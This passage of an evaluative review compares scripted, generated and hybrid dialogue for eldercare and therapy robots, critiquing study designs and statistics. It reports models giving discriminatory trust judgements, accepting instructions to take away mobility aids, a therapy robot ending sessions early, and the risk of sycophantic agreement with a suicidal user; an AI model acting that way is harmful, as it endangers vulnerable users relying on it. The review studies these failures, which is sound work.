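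The instructions to the model were only a few sentences long. They named a technique, such as finding evidence against a distorted thought, and told the model to act as a therapist who uses it. Two clinicians read about a tenth of the transcripts and found that the model began close to the exercise, then often moved away from it to explain a concept or build rapport. They considered this similar to what human therapists do. Some students, however, complained that the robot constantly advised them to calm down, tried to end conversations early, and left them to keep the discussion going. Some felt worse after a session because it had made them think about their problems.

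A second call to GPT-3.5 checked each reply by asking whether the therapist's advice was "problematic", yes or no. This question can't catch advice that is harmless but useless. "Try to calm down" would pass, even if a student had just explained that breathing exercises make them panic. Catching such replies would require asking whether the advice fits what the person has said and tried.

The students' results don't show that a more flexible conversation produces more benefit. Average psychological distress scores fell from 67.4 to 58.6 in the robot group and from 64.1 to 46.3 in the worksheet group, but didn't change significantly in the chatbot group. The researchers tested each group separately, so this doesn't prove that worksheets work better than the robot. Anxiety fell significantly during sessions on five of the eight required days with the robot, two with the chatbot and none with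 worksheets, but the robot group started out more anxious than the chatbot group, so it had more room to improve. The researchers also excluded anyone with moderately severe or severe depression, so the study provides no evidence about the people whom bad advice could harm most.

### Discriminatory and dangerous replies

Openly offensive replies were rare in these conversations. Haru's transcripts contain two ethical violations in 396 turns, one of them after speech recognition confused "joking" with "choking". But small studies with volunteers seldom include the situations where a model is most likely to behave badly.

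Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, created such situations with written prompts instead of robot conversations. For example, one prompt described a factory robot that had to decide whether its trust in a person should be low, medium or high. The researchers changed only the description of the person. They took the model's choice to be

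$$\hat{l} = \underset{l \in L}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p(l \mid i)$$

where $i$ is the prompt, $L$ is the list of permitted answers, and $p(l \mid i)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $l$. Models labelled people described as "mute" or "gypsy" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied" or "European". The researchers included derogatory terms on purpose, because users may use them.

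A hybrid robot might use this kind of constrained decision to choose the next exercise. The list guarantees a valid answer but doesn't prevent a prejudiced one. A robot's profile of its user may well include age and disability, so a designer should run each decision twice, changing only one of those details. Some differences are right, since a wheelchair user needs different stretches, but using a wheelchair is no reason to be offered easier word games.

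In a second test, every model accepted harmful free-form instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. This is more relevant to robots that can move objects than to a talking companion, but a talking robot can also cause injury if it agrees with someone who plans to leave their walking frame behind.

Speech recognition can discriminate too. Before the study with Blossom, the researchers tested seven open-source recognisers and found that all performed poorly across their students' accents, so they had participants type instead. A scripted robot that listens for spoken answers would have the same problem.

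### Which errors stronger models remove

Most of these studies used GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, which developers have since replaced several times. Qiu, Liu and Hao conclude in their June 2026 review, *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, that reliability failures persist, but part of their evidence comes from the same GPT-3.5 studies in Stockholm and Ghent. They also found that few studies systematically report how their robots fail, which makes it hard to compare old and new models. Blavette and colleagues' hospital robot had fewer comprehension failures after they added a language model, but that comparison doesn't show what a stronger model would add.

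The table combines the newer cases in the review with results from earlier sections.

| Error | Newer evidence | Effect of stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent replies | 88 to 92 per cent of GPT-4o's replies fitted the conversation in Zhao and colleagues' study | Probably reduced |
| Repetition | Fu and colleagues' participants still found a GPT-4o robot repetitive | Similar-sounding replies remain; exact loops little tested |
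| Invented facts | Fu and colleagues saw none, but had only 11 short sessions | Little tested in robots |
| Outdated information | One hospital robot used approved sources to constrain its answers | Unchanged unless the program supplies current facts |
| Interruptions | Delays and speech problems continued in a retirement home | Largely unchanged |
| Breaks of character | The Ghent team's reminder seemed to help, but with an old model and no counts | Little tested |
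| Unfit advice | GPT-4o sometimes used language too complex for people with dementia | Still present |
| Offensive or harmful content | Fu and colleagues saw none | Little tested in robots |

The conclusion about incoherent replies has the least direct support, because the studies used different measures. The raters of the Haru transcripts found no model error in 83 per cent of turns, while Zhao and colleagues' raters judged only whether a reply fitted. The conclusion is still reasonable, since newer models are much better at following a long conversation. But Kelly and colleagues found that even the best models of late 2026 are not fully consistent on easy questions.

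A stronger model helps most when the request already contains everything needed for a good reply. The request was complete when Pepper recommended skiing on a baking tray, and a current model would be unlikely to say that. But no model can work out from a date and a city that it is snowing, remember a session that the program didn't save, or respond to the end of a sentence that the microphone didn't record. Designers have to fix these errors with a weather service, a stored record or a longer silence limit.

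Unsuitable advice falls between these cases. A better model can take into account that a student has already tried breathing exercises, if the student said so. It may still infer the wrong mood from words alone. Qiu and colleagues describe a study in which older adults called an android a good listener, but its emotional responses sometimes didn't match theirs and disrupted rapport.

Even a much more accurate model would make some errors in daily use. At the rate in the second Furhat study, someone who had a seven-minute conversation every day would hear roughly 17 invented or outdated statements a month. If a current model made one-twentieth as many, that person would still hear roughly ten a year, and might be less likely to question them because the robot was usually right.

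## Experiments comparing scripted, generated and mixed dialogue

To help designers choose between a script and a language model, researchers have to let people try both. Counting the language model's errors isn't enough, because scripted robots make mistakes too. Pozzi, Nasato and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalization and Generative Dialogue in Social Robotics for Eldercare* that most teams check only whether a robot with a language model works, and few compare it with a conventional one.

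### Three conversations with the same robot

One experiment used TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, a movable head and no facial expressions. Eighteen adults with an average age of 22 and eighteen with an average age of 76 each had three conversations with it, in random order. Each conversation lasted about five minutes.

The robot followed a script in one conversation and used replies written by GPT-3.5 in another. In the third, GPT-3.5 also received a profile with the person's gender, age range, education, work history, three interests and scores on a personality test. The robot's body, voice and speech recogniser were the same in all three.

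The robot followed a script with no branches. When someone stopped speaking, it said the next line without analysing what the person had said. Each line began with a generic acknowledgement, such as "I see" or "Oh, cool", and ended with a question.

Suppose a script like this asks Ruth how she spent Sunday and then continues, "Oh, cool. What kind of music do you like?" If she went to the seaside, "Oh, cool" fits, and the new question may keep her from noticing that the robot said nothing about the sea. But if she was at her sister's hospital bed, "Oh, cool" is a terrible reply. "I see" would be safer in both cases but would sound less interested. Pozzi and colleagues report that this design usually keeps up the impression that the robot is responding to what people say. González and colleagues' home robot also didn't use the content of people's answers, but its users knew that.

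The prompts told GPT-3.5 to entertain the person, ask a question if nobody had asked one, ask the person to repeat themselves when the transcript made no sense, and keep each reply within 500 words. A 500-word reply takes more than three minutes to say at an ordinary speaking rate, so the limit did little to keep replies short.

After each conversation, people filled in a 25-item questionnaire with eleven scales, including trust, enjoyment, usefulness and intention to use the robot. The table gives the overall results. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

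| What might affect the ratings | p-value | Effect size (η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of dialogue | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Age group | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Type of dialogue having a different effect in each age group | 0.005 | 0.04 |

The first row shows no significant difference between the three types of dialogue across both age groups, but combining the groups partly hides a difference between them. The third row shows that younger adults, on average, rated the scripted robot as less sociable, adaptive and useful than the two model-based versions, but older adults did not.

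The researchers then compared the versions two at a time. Three pairs on eleven scales make 33 comparisons for each age group. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual threshold would be $1 - 0.95^{33}$, or about 82 per cent. To prevent this, the team used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

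$$\frac{0.05}{33} \approx 0.0015$$

No pairwise difference passed this stricter test.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

The correction makes false alarms rare, but it also makes real differences easy to miss. Suppose older adults prefer one version by half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation measures how much the gap between a person's two ratings varies from one person to the next. With 18 people, a test at the 0.0015 threshold would detect this preference only about 9 per cent of the time, and a test at the usual 0.05 threshold would detect it about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of passing the stricter test, the true difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large.

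To show that two versions are equally good, researchers need a different kind of test, in which they first decide the largest difference that would be unimportant, then check whether the plausible range for the true difference lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Eighteen people rate the model 0.1 points higher on average, and the standard deviation of their individual differences is 1 point. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, which is compatible with no difference but also with a meaningful preference for either version. It would take about 100 people to narrow the interval to 0.2 points on either side of the average.

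Neither kind of dialogue is therefore likely to have a very large advantage in a five-minute chat with this robot, but the experiment does not rule out moderate differences. Technical problems may also have hidden some of them.

| Version | Average delay before the robot's reply |
|---|---|
| Script | 9.7 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.6 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 with profile | 13.2 seconds |

A scripted robot can normally answer much faster than one that has to wait for a model. In this experiment, most of the delay affected all three versions because, to avoid interrupting people, the program waited for the recogniser to return two empty results in a row before passing on what they had said. The scripted robot was therefore very slow, and the generated ones were only slightly slower. A faster recogniser might have made the script's speed advantage more noticeable, because three extra seconds matter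 more after a two-second wait than after a ten-second one.

In interviews, 8 of the 18 older adults said the robot's speech was sometimes hard to understand. When they couldn't make out a reply, they couldn't judge how well it fitted what they had said. Others were unsure when the robot was listening, and some suggested coloured lights like those on GRACE to show this.

Some participants noticed a difference between the scripted and generated conversations, but even their questionnaire answers did not distinguish between them. The profile also visibly affected the conversations, since the model regularly chose topics from the person's interests. The questionnaire asked about the robot in general and may not have been specific enough to detect these differences. A direct question such as "Which of the three robots would you like to talk to again?" would have been useful.

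### A hospital robot before and after a language model

One study found much larger differences, but its design was weaker. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) analysed videos of 28 patients at a geriatric day hospital in Paris. The patients asked the robot ARI their own questions about directions, appointments or entertainment.

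In wave 1 (May to July 2023), ten patients used the robot with a dialogue system that combined rules, stored replies and basic text generation. In wave 2 (September to December), another 18 patients used it with a new system built around Vicuna-13B, an open language model that ran on the project's own servers. The study therefore compares a system that relied mainly on a model with an early hybrid, rather than with a purely scripted system.

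The researchers defined an interaction as everything from the person's first words to the robot's response or failure to respond. An interaction was a success if the robot gave a relevant and coherent answer. One interaction could contain several kinds of error.

| Share of interactions | Wave 1 (36 interactions) | Wave 2 (94 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot failed to understand | 47.2% | 17.0% |
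| Inappropriate reply | 36.1% | 14.9% |
| Reply cut off before the end | 0% | 14.9% |
| Technical fault | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| No error | 27.8% | 70.2% |
| Success | 25.0% | 74.5% |

An inappropriate reply might be coherent but not answer the question. For example, when asked "What time is my appointment?", the robot gave the hospital's opening hours.

Cut-off replies appeared only after the change. One ended, "The toilets are on your left as you come out of ..." Incomplete directions can be worse than "I don't understand", because the person may set off the wrong way instead of asking a nurse. A hospital has a fixed number of toilets, so the developers could script these directions and use the model to recognise the many ways people ask for them.

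Patients' average ratings also rose, from 12.8 to 20.8 out of 30 for acceptability and from 40.0 to 60.4 out of 100 for usability. Both were still below the levels the researchers considered high, about 26 and 71.

Blavette and colleagues warn against crediting the model with all of this. The developers also improved the on-screen transcript and the robot's vision software between the waves. Different people took part in each wave, and those in the second may have asked easier questions. But patients in the second wave scored lower on a 30-point test of cognitive function (25.3 on average, against 28.0 in the first), which probably worked against the new system because it might have made conversation harder for them.

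The analysis also left out 13 of the 41 people recruited. Some had refused to engage with the robot, some had sessions with technical malfunctions, and others had withdrawn their consent to filming. Including them might have lowered the success rates.

The p-values for errors and success are too low because the tests treat the 130 interactions as independent, although they came from only 28 people. A patient with a quiet voice, for example, might account for five failures in a row. The rise in success from 25.0 to 74.5 per cent is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller changes are less certain.

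Patients' visible engagement did not change significantly, even though the robot successfully answered far more questions. People who talked more rated the robot as less acceptable. Blavette and colleagues suggest that some talked more because they were trying to correct misunderstandings. Long answers are therefore a poor sign of success unless someone checks what people said.

### A larger study of the same robot

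The companion study by Blavette and colleagues covers the same robot and hospital but has more participants (65 patients and 32 relatives) and a third wave. Acceptability rose from 15.4 to 20.9 out of 30 between the first two waves, similar to the rise in the video study.

The paper credits the gains in acceptability and usability to successive improvements to the system, especially the language model. But the study didn't randomly assign people to versions, so it can't separate the model's effect from that of the other changes either.

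*Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* also reports two waves of tests at a geriatric day-care facility in Paris, with more than 60 users. The paper comes from SPRING, the European project that developed ARI's software for these studies. The three papers probably share participants, so they should not count as independent evidence that a language model helps.

A stronger design would have run both dialogue systems during the same months and randomly assigned each patient to one. Improvements to the screen or microphone would then have benefited both groups equally.

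### Short instructions for a simple task

*Evaluating Efficiency and Engagement in Scripted and LLM-Enhanced Human-Robot Interactions* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2025) used an industrial task. A small NAO robot mounted on a forklift asked people to pick up a box and place it on the forks. The task has little to do with care, but as in an exercise session, the robot gives an instruction, checks whether the person has followed it, and moves on.

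Fifteen people aged 20 to 65 did the task with both versions of the robot, in random order. In the scripted version, the robot gave its instructions on a fixed schedule and repeated the last one until the box was in place. In the other version, GPT-4o mini generated the instructions. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the person was looking, and a program gave the model a text description of the objects in view. If the person stood still and looked at an object for more than three seconds, or did nothing for seven, the model produced a new prompt. This version was a hybrid because it used the same scripted opening and closing steps as the first.

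| Measure | Scripted | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (median score) | 42 | 44 |
| Perceived intelligence (median, out of 25) | 16 | 17 |
| Likeability (median, out of 25) | 20 | 20 |
| Average length of a period of work on the task | 10.1 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Average length of a period of interaction with the robot | 10.4 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

The paper's abstract reports higher subjective ratings for the model, but none of the differences was significant (for trust, p = 0.32). The researchers also used statistical tests meant for two separate groups, although the same people rated both versions. Tests that compare each person's two ratings would usually have been more sensitive.

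The script worked about as well as the model for getting the task done. It gave short commands such as "Put the brown box" and then "On the forks". The model took about 2.5 seconds to respond and sometimes added remarks such as "It seems you are looking in the right direction". People looked longer at the robot and the task objects when the model generated the dialogue, which Schreiter and colleagues interpret as sustained engagement. But people may look longer at a robot because it talks longer, or because they are waiting for it to finish. In a balance exercise, Ruth would probably be safer with "Left foot back" than with a comment on her progress.

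The paper also estimates that an interaction used 506 watt-hours with the script and 538 to 580 with the model. These figures are hard to believe, because a 500-watt computer would have to run for about an hour to use that much energy, far longer than it takes to move a box.

The task gave the model few chances to be useful because people had only one box and one place to put it. Nobody told the robot that they had a bad back or asked whether a different box would do. A fair test of flexibility needs some situations the scriptwriter did not foresee.

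### Chatbots guided by a therapy script

A study of text chatbots comes closer to the comparison that robot designers need. *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) compares a scripted chatbot with one that used a language model without a script and two that used script-guided models. The chatbots used motivational interviewing and cognitive behavioural therapy to encourage people to be more physically active.

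Fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote 1,876 lines on 26 topics. The lines form trees that branch depending on the person's answers. In one example, the chatbot asks how confident the person is, from 0 to 10, that they will reach tomorrow's step goal. If the person says 7, it asks why they chose 7 and not 5, and then what would have to change for them to choose 9.

The researchers built four chatbots.

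- The rule-based chatbot used only the authored lines and branches.
- The free chatbot was GPT-4o with a role, a topic and a definition of that topic, but no script.
- The fine-tuned chatbot was GPT-4o with further training on the script.
- The prompted chatbot was GPT-4o with access to the script during the conversation.

For the prompted chatbot, the program gives the model the conversation so far and the continuations that the tree allows at that point. The model has to follow one of these branches, but it can adapt the wording to what the person has just said. Suppose someone answers the question about confidence with "Seven, but does walking the dog count?" The rule-based chatbot can only look for the nearest branch, while the prompted one can say that walking the dog counts and then ask why the person chose 7 and not 5. One participant praised this ability to answer a question and return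 to the earlier subject.

In the first study, 43 people tried all four chatbots online and rated each from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Rule-based | Free model | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics completed | 100% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 97.6% |
| Scripted questions asked | 98.8% | 12.6% | 70.2% | 96.4% |
| Language quality | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.60 | 3.95 |
| Empathy | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.07 |
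| Users' view of how well it followed motivational interviewing | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.74 |
| Motivation to change | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.42 |

The prompted chatbot asked nearly as many of the scripted questions as the rule-based one, and users rated it higher on language, empathy and motivation. This contradicts the simple trade-off argument, since the prompted chatbot gained a lot of flexibility while losing very little fidelity to the protocol. The method matters, however, because the fine-tuned chatbot learned from the same script but skipped almost a third of the questions. Sun and colleagues think that fine-tuning may have made it harder for the model to both follow the tree and respond to unexpected remarks.

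The free model did better than its 12.6 per cent suggests, because it never received the experts' questions and could ask them only by coincidence. It may have asked other questions that a therapist would consider just as good. The users' ratings are a fairer comparison, and they were equal for the free and rule-based models on following motivational interviewing. But users are not trained to judge this, and a therapist reading the transcripts might have disagreed.

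The statistical standard is also less strict than in the TIAGo study. The researchers compared three model-based chatbots with the rule-based one on eight ratings, for 24 comparisons in total. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.002, but the smallest reported p-values are about 0.01. The prompted chatbot had the highest average on all eight ratings, so its advantage may well be real, but the evidence for any single rating is modest. Pozzi and colleagues might also have reported some significant differences if they had used the looser standard.

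### Less script for a similar result

Writing 1,876 lines is a lot of work, so Sun and colleagues tested a version that needs fewer. At each turn, it calls a model once to choose whether to ask a question, reflect what the person has said, or give advice, and again to write the reply. For questions and advice, the model has to find a suitable authored line and reword it. It can write reflections, which carry less risk, without an authored line.

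This version needs 501 scripted questions and 203 pieces of advice, or 37.5 per cent of the full script. Scriptwriters no longer have to write reflections or plan every branch. The researchers did not measure how much time this saves, and the remaining lines may be the hardest to write.

Twenty-one people took part in a ten-day test, and all of them used the rule-based chatbot for five days. For the other five, about half used the fully scripted prompted version and the rest used the new one. Average empathy ratings were 3.54 for the prompted version and 3.70 for the new one, both well above those for the rule-based chatbot (2.81 and 2.67 in the two groups). None of the seven ratings differed significantly between the two model-based versions, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the two versions performed comparably.

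The ratings are encouraging, but each group had about ten people, so the test could have missed a considerable difference. This conclusion has the same weakness as a claim that TIAGo's three versions were equally good.

The choice of strategy also needs more testing. When the researchers tried models on transcripts of motivational interviewing demonstrations, GPT-4's choice matched the human labels 50 per cent of the time, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o's matched them 63.6 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues argue that several strategies can suit the same moment, which is often true. But a program that reflects when it should ask can postpone a required question indefinitely. In Ruth's case, a rule should make the program ask about her knee before any stretching begins.

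Average motivation to change rose from 3.74 to 4.07 with the rule-based chatbot, and to 4.13 and 4.14 with the two model-based chatbots. The rule-based chatbot seemed much less empathetic, but people who used it ended up almost as motivated. Daily step counts rose with both model-based chatbots and fell until the fourth day with the rule-based one, but the groups were so small that a few unusually active people could have produced this pattern.

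A robot might not do as well as these chatbots, because the chatbots' users typed. Speech would add interruptions, delays and misheard answers, and a misheard answer could send the model down the wrong branch. The method also needs a suitable script, so it fits an exercise programme better than a conversation about someone's childhood.

### Few people and short encounters

The table shows which kinds of dialogue each experiment included. It also lists the three-person pilot of StretchBot, the exercise robot with a verifier.

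| Study | Script alone | Mainly or only a model | Hybrid or script-guided model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pozzi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | 36 |
| Blavette and colleagues (video study) | No | Yes | Yes | 28 |
| Schreiter and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | 15 |
| StretchBot | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Sun and colleagues, first study (text) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 43 |

Only the text study compares a hybrid with both a pure script and a freely generating model; none of these robot studies does. The argument that a hybrid robot combines the advantages of both therefore rests mainly on evidence from chatbots and on reasoning from the separate strengths of scripted and generated dialogue.

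Systematic reviews find similar weaknesses in the wider research. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026), in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, reviewed 40 studies, 24 of which used socially assistive robots. Twenty-six had fewer than 30 participants. Only eight were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated none of the outcomes in those trials at low risk of bias. Of the other 32, they judged 19 to be at serious risk of bias and six at critical risk. Common reasons were that researchers had recruited whoever was convenient, had not controlled for other influences, or had reported results selectively.

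Eight of the 40 systems used language models or other generative AI. The reviewers found no adequately powered randomised trial that compared such a system with usual care. They also excluded studies that compared one conversational system with another, so the review can't show whether scripts or models work better.

Chan and colleagues report that average conversation length with a virtual-reality companion for care-home residents with dementia increased 18-fold after its developers added GPT-3.5, from 2 minutes 48 seconds to 53 minutes 50 seconds. But their own table of studies gives the second figure as the length of the longest sessions. The two versions also had different users, ten in each group. Conversations probably did get longer, but these figures don't show by how much. The hospital videos also showed that more talk doesn't always make a conversation better.

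In a smaller comparison from the same review, seven people in Peru who cared for relatives with dementia tried two versions of a text chatbot, one rule-based and one using GPT-3.5. They rated the generative version higher for understanding, empathy and knowledge, but worried that it might give inaccurate information. The knowledge rating shows only how knowledgeable the chatbot seemed, so someone would have to check its answers for accuracy.

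Many participants are also healthier than the people these robots are for. The older adults in Pozzi and colleagues' study were volunteers at a university, who probably already liked technology. The GRACE study, which produced high ratings, excluded people with cognitive impairments. Even the Paris patients had an average cognitive score of 26.3 out of 30, within the normal range. A healthy volunteer can laugh off an irrelevant reply or rephrase the question, but a person with dementia may not realise that the robot has misunderstood.

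The encounters are usually short. Interactions in the Paris videos averaged 52 seconds, and TIAGo's conversations lasted five minutes. Wang and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of robots with language models and describe most of the evidence as "snapshot" observations and the research as largely exploratory. Short tests can miss the weaknesses of both scripted and generated dialogue. They don't show the repetition that would make a script tiresome after a month, and they give a model few chances to invent a fact, contradict its replies from the week before or lose track of a promise.

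These studies also used older models. Pozzi and colleagues published in March 2026 but collected their data in May 2024, with a model that was already being superseded, and the Paris videos date from 2023. Stronger models would probably give more relevant replies, so the results may underestimate what generated replies can now achieve. The results also provide little evidence about whether a better reply is worth a longer wait.

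### What the questionnaires leave out

Most of these comparisons ask people how they felt about the robot, which matters because people can stop using a robot they dislike. But questionnaires about warmth and intelligence mainly measure qualities that a language model is meant to improve. Arguments for a script include that it delivers every required step and gives the same instruction each time. None of the robot comparisons in the table measured either. The chatbot study counted scripted questions, and the free model and the script differed most on that measure.

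Suppose Ruth tries two exercise robots. The first chats pleasantly about her garden but doesn't ask about her knee, while the second asks about her knee and says "I see" to everything else. She might well rate the first robot as more trustworthy, because she doesn't know which question it left out. A physiotherapist with the transcripts and the protocol would rate the robots differently from Ruth.

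Chan and colleagues' review includes a randomised trial of 66 older adults with mild to moderate dementia. Those who used a social robot called PIO gained an average of 3.9 points on a 30-point cognitive test, while the control group barely changed. Depression did not differ significantly between the groups. The reviewers found no randomised trials comparing language-model systems with usual care, so PIO presumably used a more conventional dialogue system. The trial did not compare different kinds of dialogue, so it remains unknown whether generated replies would have changed the gain.

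## Hard cases in deciding which moments to script

Designers who mix scripted and generated lines often script the risky moments and generate the rest. For example, StretchBot's designers recommended fixed rules for safety-critical constraints, and GRACE uses generated lines only during small talk.

1. A program can recognise a risky moment before the robot responds.
2. A prepared line suits that moment.
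3. A generated line would be worse.

The other half of the rule also depends on generated lines doing more good than scripted ones when little is at stake, and it is still unclear from the robot comparisons whether they do.

### The premises and their weak points

Some moments, such as the medication reminder and the standing stretches, are risky because of where they come in the interaction, so an author knows in advance that they need care. Others become risky only when the person answers.

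*Let's make up a story* (Hsu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small humanoid robot that helped people at a memory-care facility invent stories about pictures. Sixteen people aged 71 to 91 took part in 19 sessions, which averaged 16 minutes, and a researcher chose the robot's prompts. One picture showed a boy with a paper boat beside a lake. When the robot asked a woman whether the picture brought back any memories, she said that when she was four and couldn't swim, a pony had carried her into deep water and a man had rescued her. She told the story readily, but another person might have remembered a child who drowned, and a clinician reading the script would probably not have marked the question as dangerous.

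The program therefore has to judge answers as they come, which is a constrained decision, and it will miss some. CLARITY's detector missed about half of the emergencies in its test. The best reply to this objection is that a program can ask a gentle scripted question on slight suspicion, and phone someone only if the answer increases it. Suppose $p$ is the probability that a remark signals danger, $c$ is the cost of asking an unnecessary question, and $L$ is the cost of missing real danger. Asking costs $(1-p)c$ on average and staying quiet costs $pL$, so the robot should ask whenever

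$$p > \frac{c}{c + L}$$

If missing the danger is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the robot should ask once the probability of danger reaches about 0.1 per cent. A needless midnight call to Ruth's daughter is much worse than an unnecessary question. If missing the danger is only 20 times as bad as that call, the robot should phone her once the probability reaches about 5 per cent.

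This works only if the model's probabilities are roughly right. Asking also becomes more of a burden if the robot does it every day. When advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, one speaker noted that people often ignore frequent alerts (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary*, 2025).

The second premise is doubtful because an author writes lines for a type of moment, but the people in those moments differ. In Hsu and colleagues' study, the researcher could at first type new lines for the robot, but a later version of the controls allowed only prepared ones. If a participant asked something unexpected, the robot repeated its question or went on to the next. Ten participants blamed themselves, 57 times in total, when they couldn't answer a prompt. One said her head was "a little foggy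 today". A scripted question that doesn't fit the person can therefore make them feel inadequate.

In an emergency, a scripted line may need to serve only one purpose. "Stay where you are. I'm calling Anna" suits most falls, even if a nurse in the room would have phrased it better. Grief and loneliness are harder to script for because no single action resolves them.

There is evidence for the third premise. Two researchers told the FDA's advisers that language models gave particularly unsafe responses to prompts about delusions and suicide. A military psychiatrist warned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. If Ruth said that nobody would miss her, a sycophantic model might agree, which would be dangerous.

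Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, is evidence that generated replies can be much better than the worst examples suggest. The team's early attempts, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, produced unsafe or ineffective replies, so experts wrote new training material by hand. In a randomised trial, users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders then improved strongly. But staff monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary, so the trial doesn't show how safe Therabot would be without them.

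### Five remarks and three designs

The remarks and responses below are invented. Edith has dementia and asks about Tom, who was her husband. Ruth makes the other four remarks.

| Remark | Script alone | Generated replies alone | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some nights I'd rather not wake up." | Continues the exercise, unless an author foresaw the phrase | Offers sympathy, and may or may not ask about suicide | Flags the remark, asks a clinician's question and contacts a person |
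| "When's Tom coming home?" | Gives the same prepared answer each time | May announce his death one day and promise his return the next | Follows an approach that the family chose, in varied words |
| "Can I skip tonight's tablet?" | "Please ask your nurse." | Gives general advice that may not fit her prescription | Plays a pharmacist's line about that tablet |
| "Are you a real person?" | "No, I'm a robot." | Probably tells the truth, unless its instructions discourage it | Gives the fixed answer, then discusses it freely |
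| "I'm fine." | Goes on to the next step | May accept the answer or press her | Asks prepared questions about her day, with one generated follow-up |

### A hint at suicide

Ruth's remark about not waking up could mean that she is in pain, tired of being ill, or thinking of ending her life. The usual advice is to ask directly about suicide, listen, and help the person reach support. Asking does not put the idea into someone's head. A clinician can write the question in advance, and much the same words suit most people: "That sounds very hard. Are you having thoughts of ending your life?"

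The rule gives a good first response here, provided the program recognises the remark. The FDA's advisers wanted trials to report false negatives, the dangerous moments a system misses. Therabot used a classifier to detect crises and offer ways to get help, and people also read all the messages.

Few providers could copy that second safeguard. If 100 robots each hear 20 remarks a day and a reader needs 15 seconds for each remark, reading them all takes more than eight hours. A remark made at 11 p.m. also can't wait for the morning shift. One company head at the meeting, whose app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation raises concerns, argued that regulations must require enough licensed staff for the number of users.

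The advisers also discussed a hypothetical prescription device that would use a language model to treat adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they thought each patient and their healthcare provider should agree beforehand on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also suggested a one-tap button to connect the patient to further support. A robot could accept a spoken phrase as well, for someone who can't reach the screen.

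Deciding what the robot should do next is harder. Suppose Ruth says yes and the program phones her daughter, whose drive over takes 25 minutes. A few scripted lines will run out in the first minute or two. A model could keep talking, but no clinician would have read its replies, and this is when a bad one could do the most harm. It would be better for the program to connect a crisis counsellor, who could talk to Ruth through the robot's loudspeaker.

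### A dead husband

Carers disagree about what to say when a woman with dementia asks for her husband, who has died. If they tell her the truth, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, and ask again an hour later. Saying he is at work is a lie, and she may wait up for him. Many carers respond to her feelings instead, and invite her to talk about him.

Even that approach needs careful wording. The past tense in "What was Tom like?" reveals that he has died, while "Tell me about Tom" does not. A scripted line can get this right, but if Edith then asks, "Is he dead?", the script needs another answer, and her family may have strong views on what it should be.

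A language model could word any of these approaches well, but it might choose a different one each time. It may mention Tom's death if Edith's profile includes it, or reassure her that he'll be back soon if the profile doesn't. The family and a nurse should therefore choose one approach and let the model vary the words. An output check could block any reply that says Tom is alive or on his way. The rule for deciding which moments to script is too crude here because it treats the choice of approach and the choice of words as one decision.

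Similar problems can arise in small talk. GRACE asks "Do you have siblings?" during onboarding, and someone with dementia might answer that her brother is visiting on Sunday, even though he died years ago. *Evaluating the GRACE voice assistant for dementia care* reports interviews with four caregivers and eight healthcare professionals, who considered onboarding and the memory exercise the most valuable parts because they were relevant to everyday life. The interviewees recommended more AI-supported personalised content, but also expected practical, technical and ethical barriers. The study did not measure how people with dementia respond to generated replies.

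Hsu and colleagues avoided language models in their study because they wanted to control the robot's words. As a compromise for a future version, they suggest scripted questions followed by generated replies, with a care partner present in case the model goes too deeply into a sensitive subject. They have not tested this. A care partner can see when Edith looks upset and take over at once, which no check on the text could do. The design suits a supervised session in a care home better than an evening when Edith is alone.

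### A tablet that the user wants to skip

Refusing to answer Ruth's question about her tablet and saying "Please ask your nurse" instead is less safe than it looks. If she asks at nine in the evening, the nurse may not be available, and Ruth will have to decide for herself. Skipping one dose of some medicines does little harm, but others are dangerous to stop suddenly.

A current language model may be able to give the general advice for a missed dose, but it may lack information about which tablet Ruth means, whether she has already taken one today, or what her doctor told her last week. The robot could ask her, but someone who needs a memory exercise may not answer correctly. A friendly model might also agree too readily with what she has already said she would like to do.

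More scripting is the best solution here. If Ruth takes five medicines and a pharmacist writes answers to four common questions about each, the robot needs only 20 lines. A model can match her question to one of them, and the robot can name the tablet so that she can correct a wrong match. The script should also have the robot ask why she wants to skip the tablet. She might say it makes her dizzy, a symptom that someone needs to know about and that a plain refusal would not have revealed.

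### "Are you a real person?"

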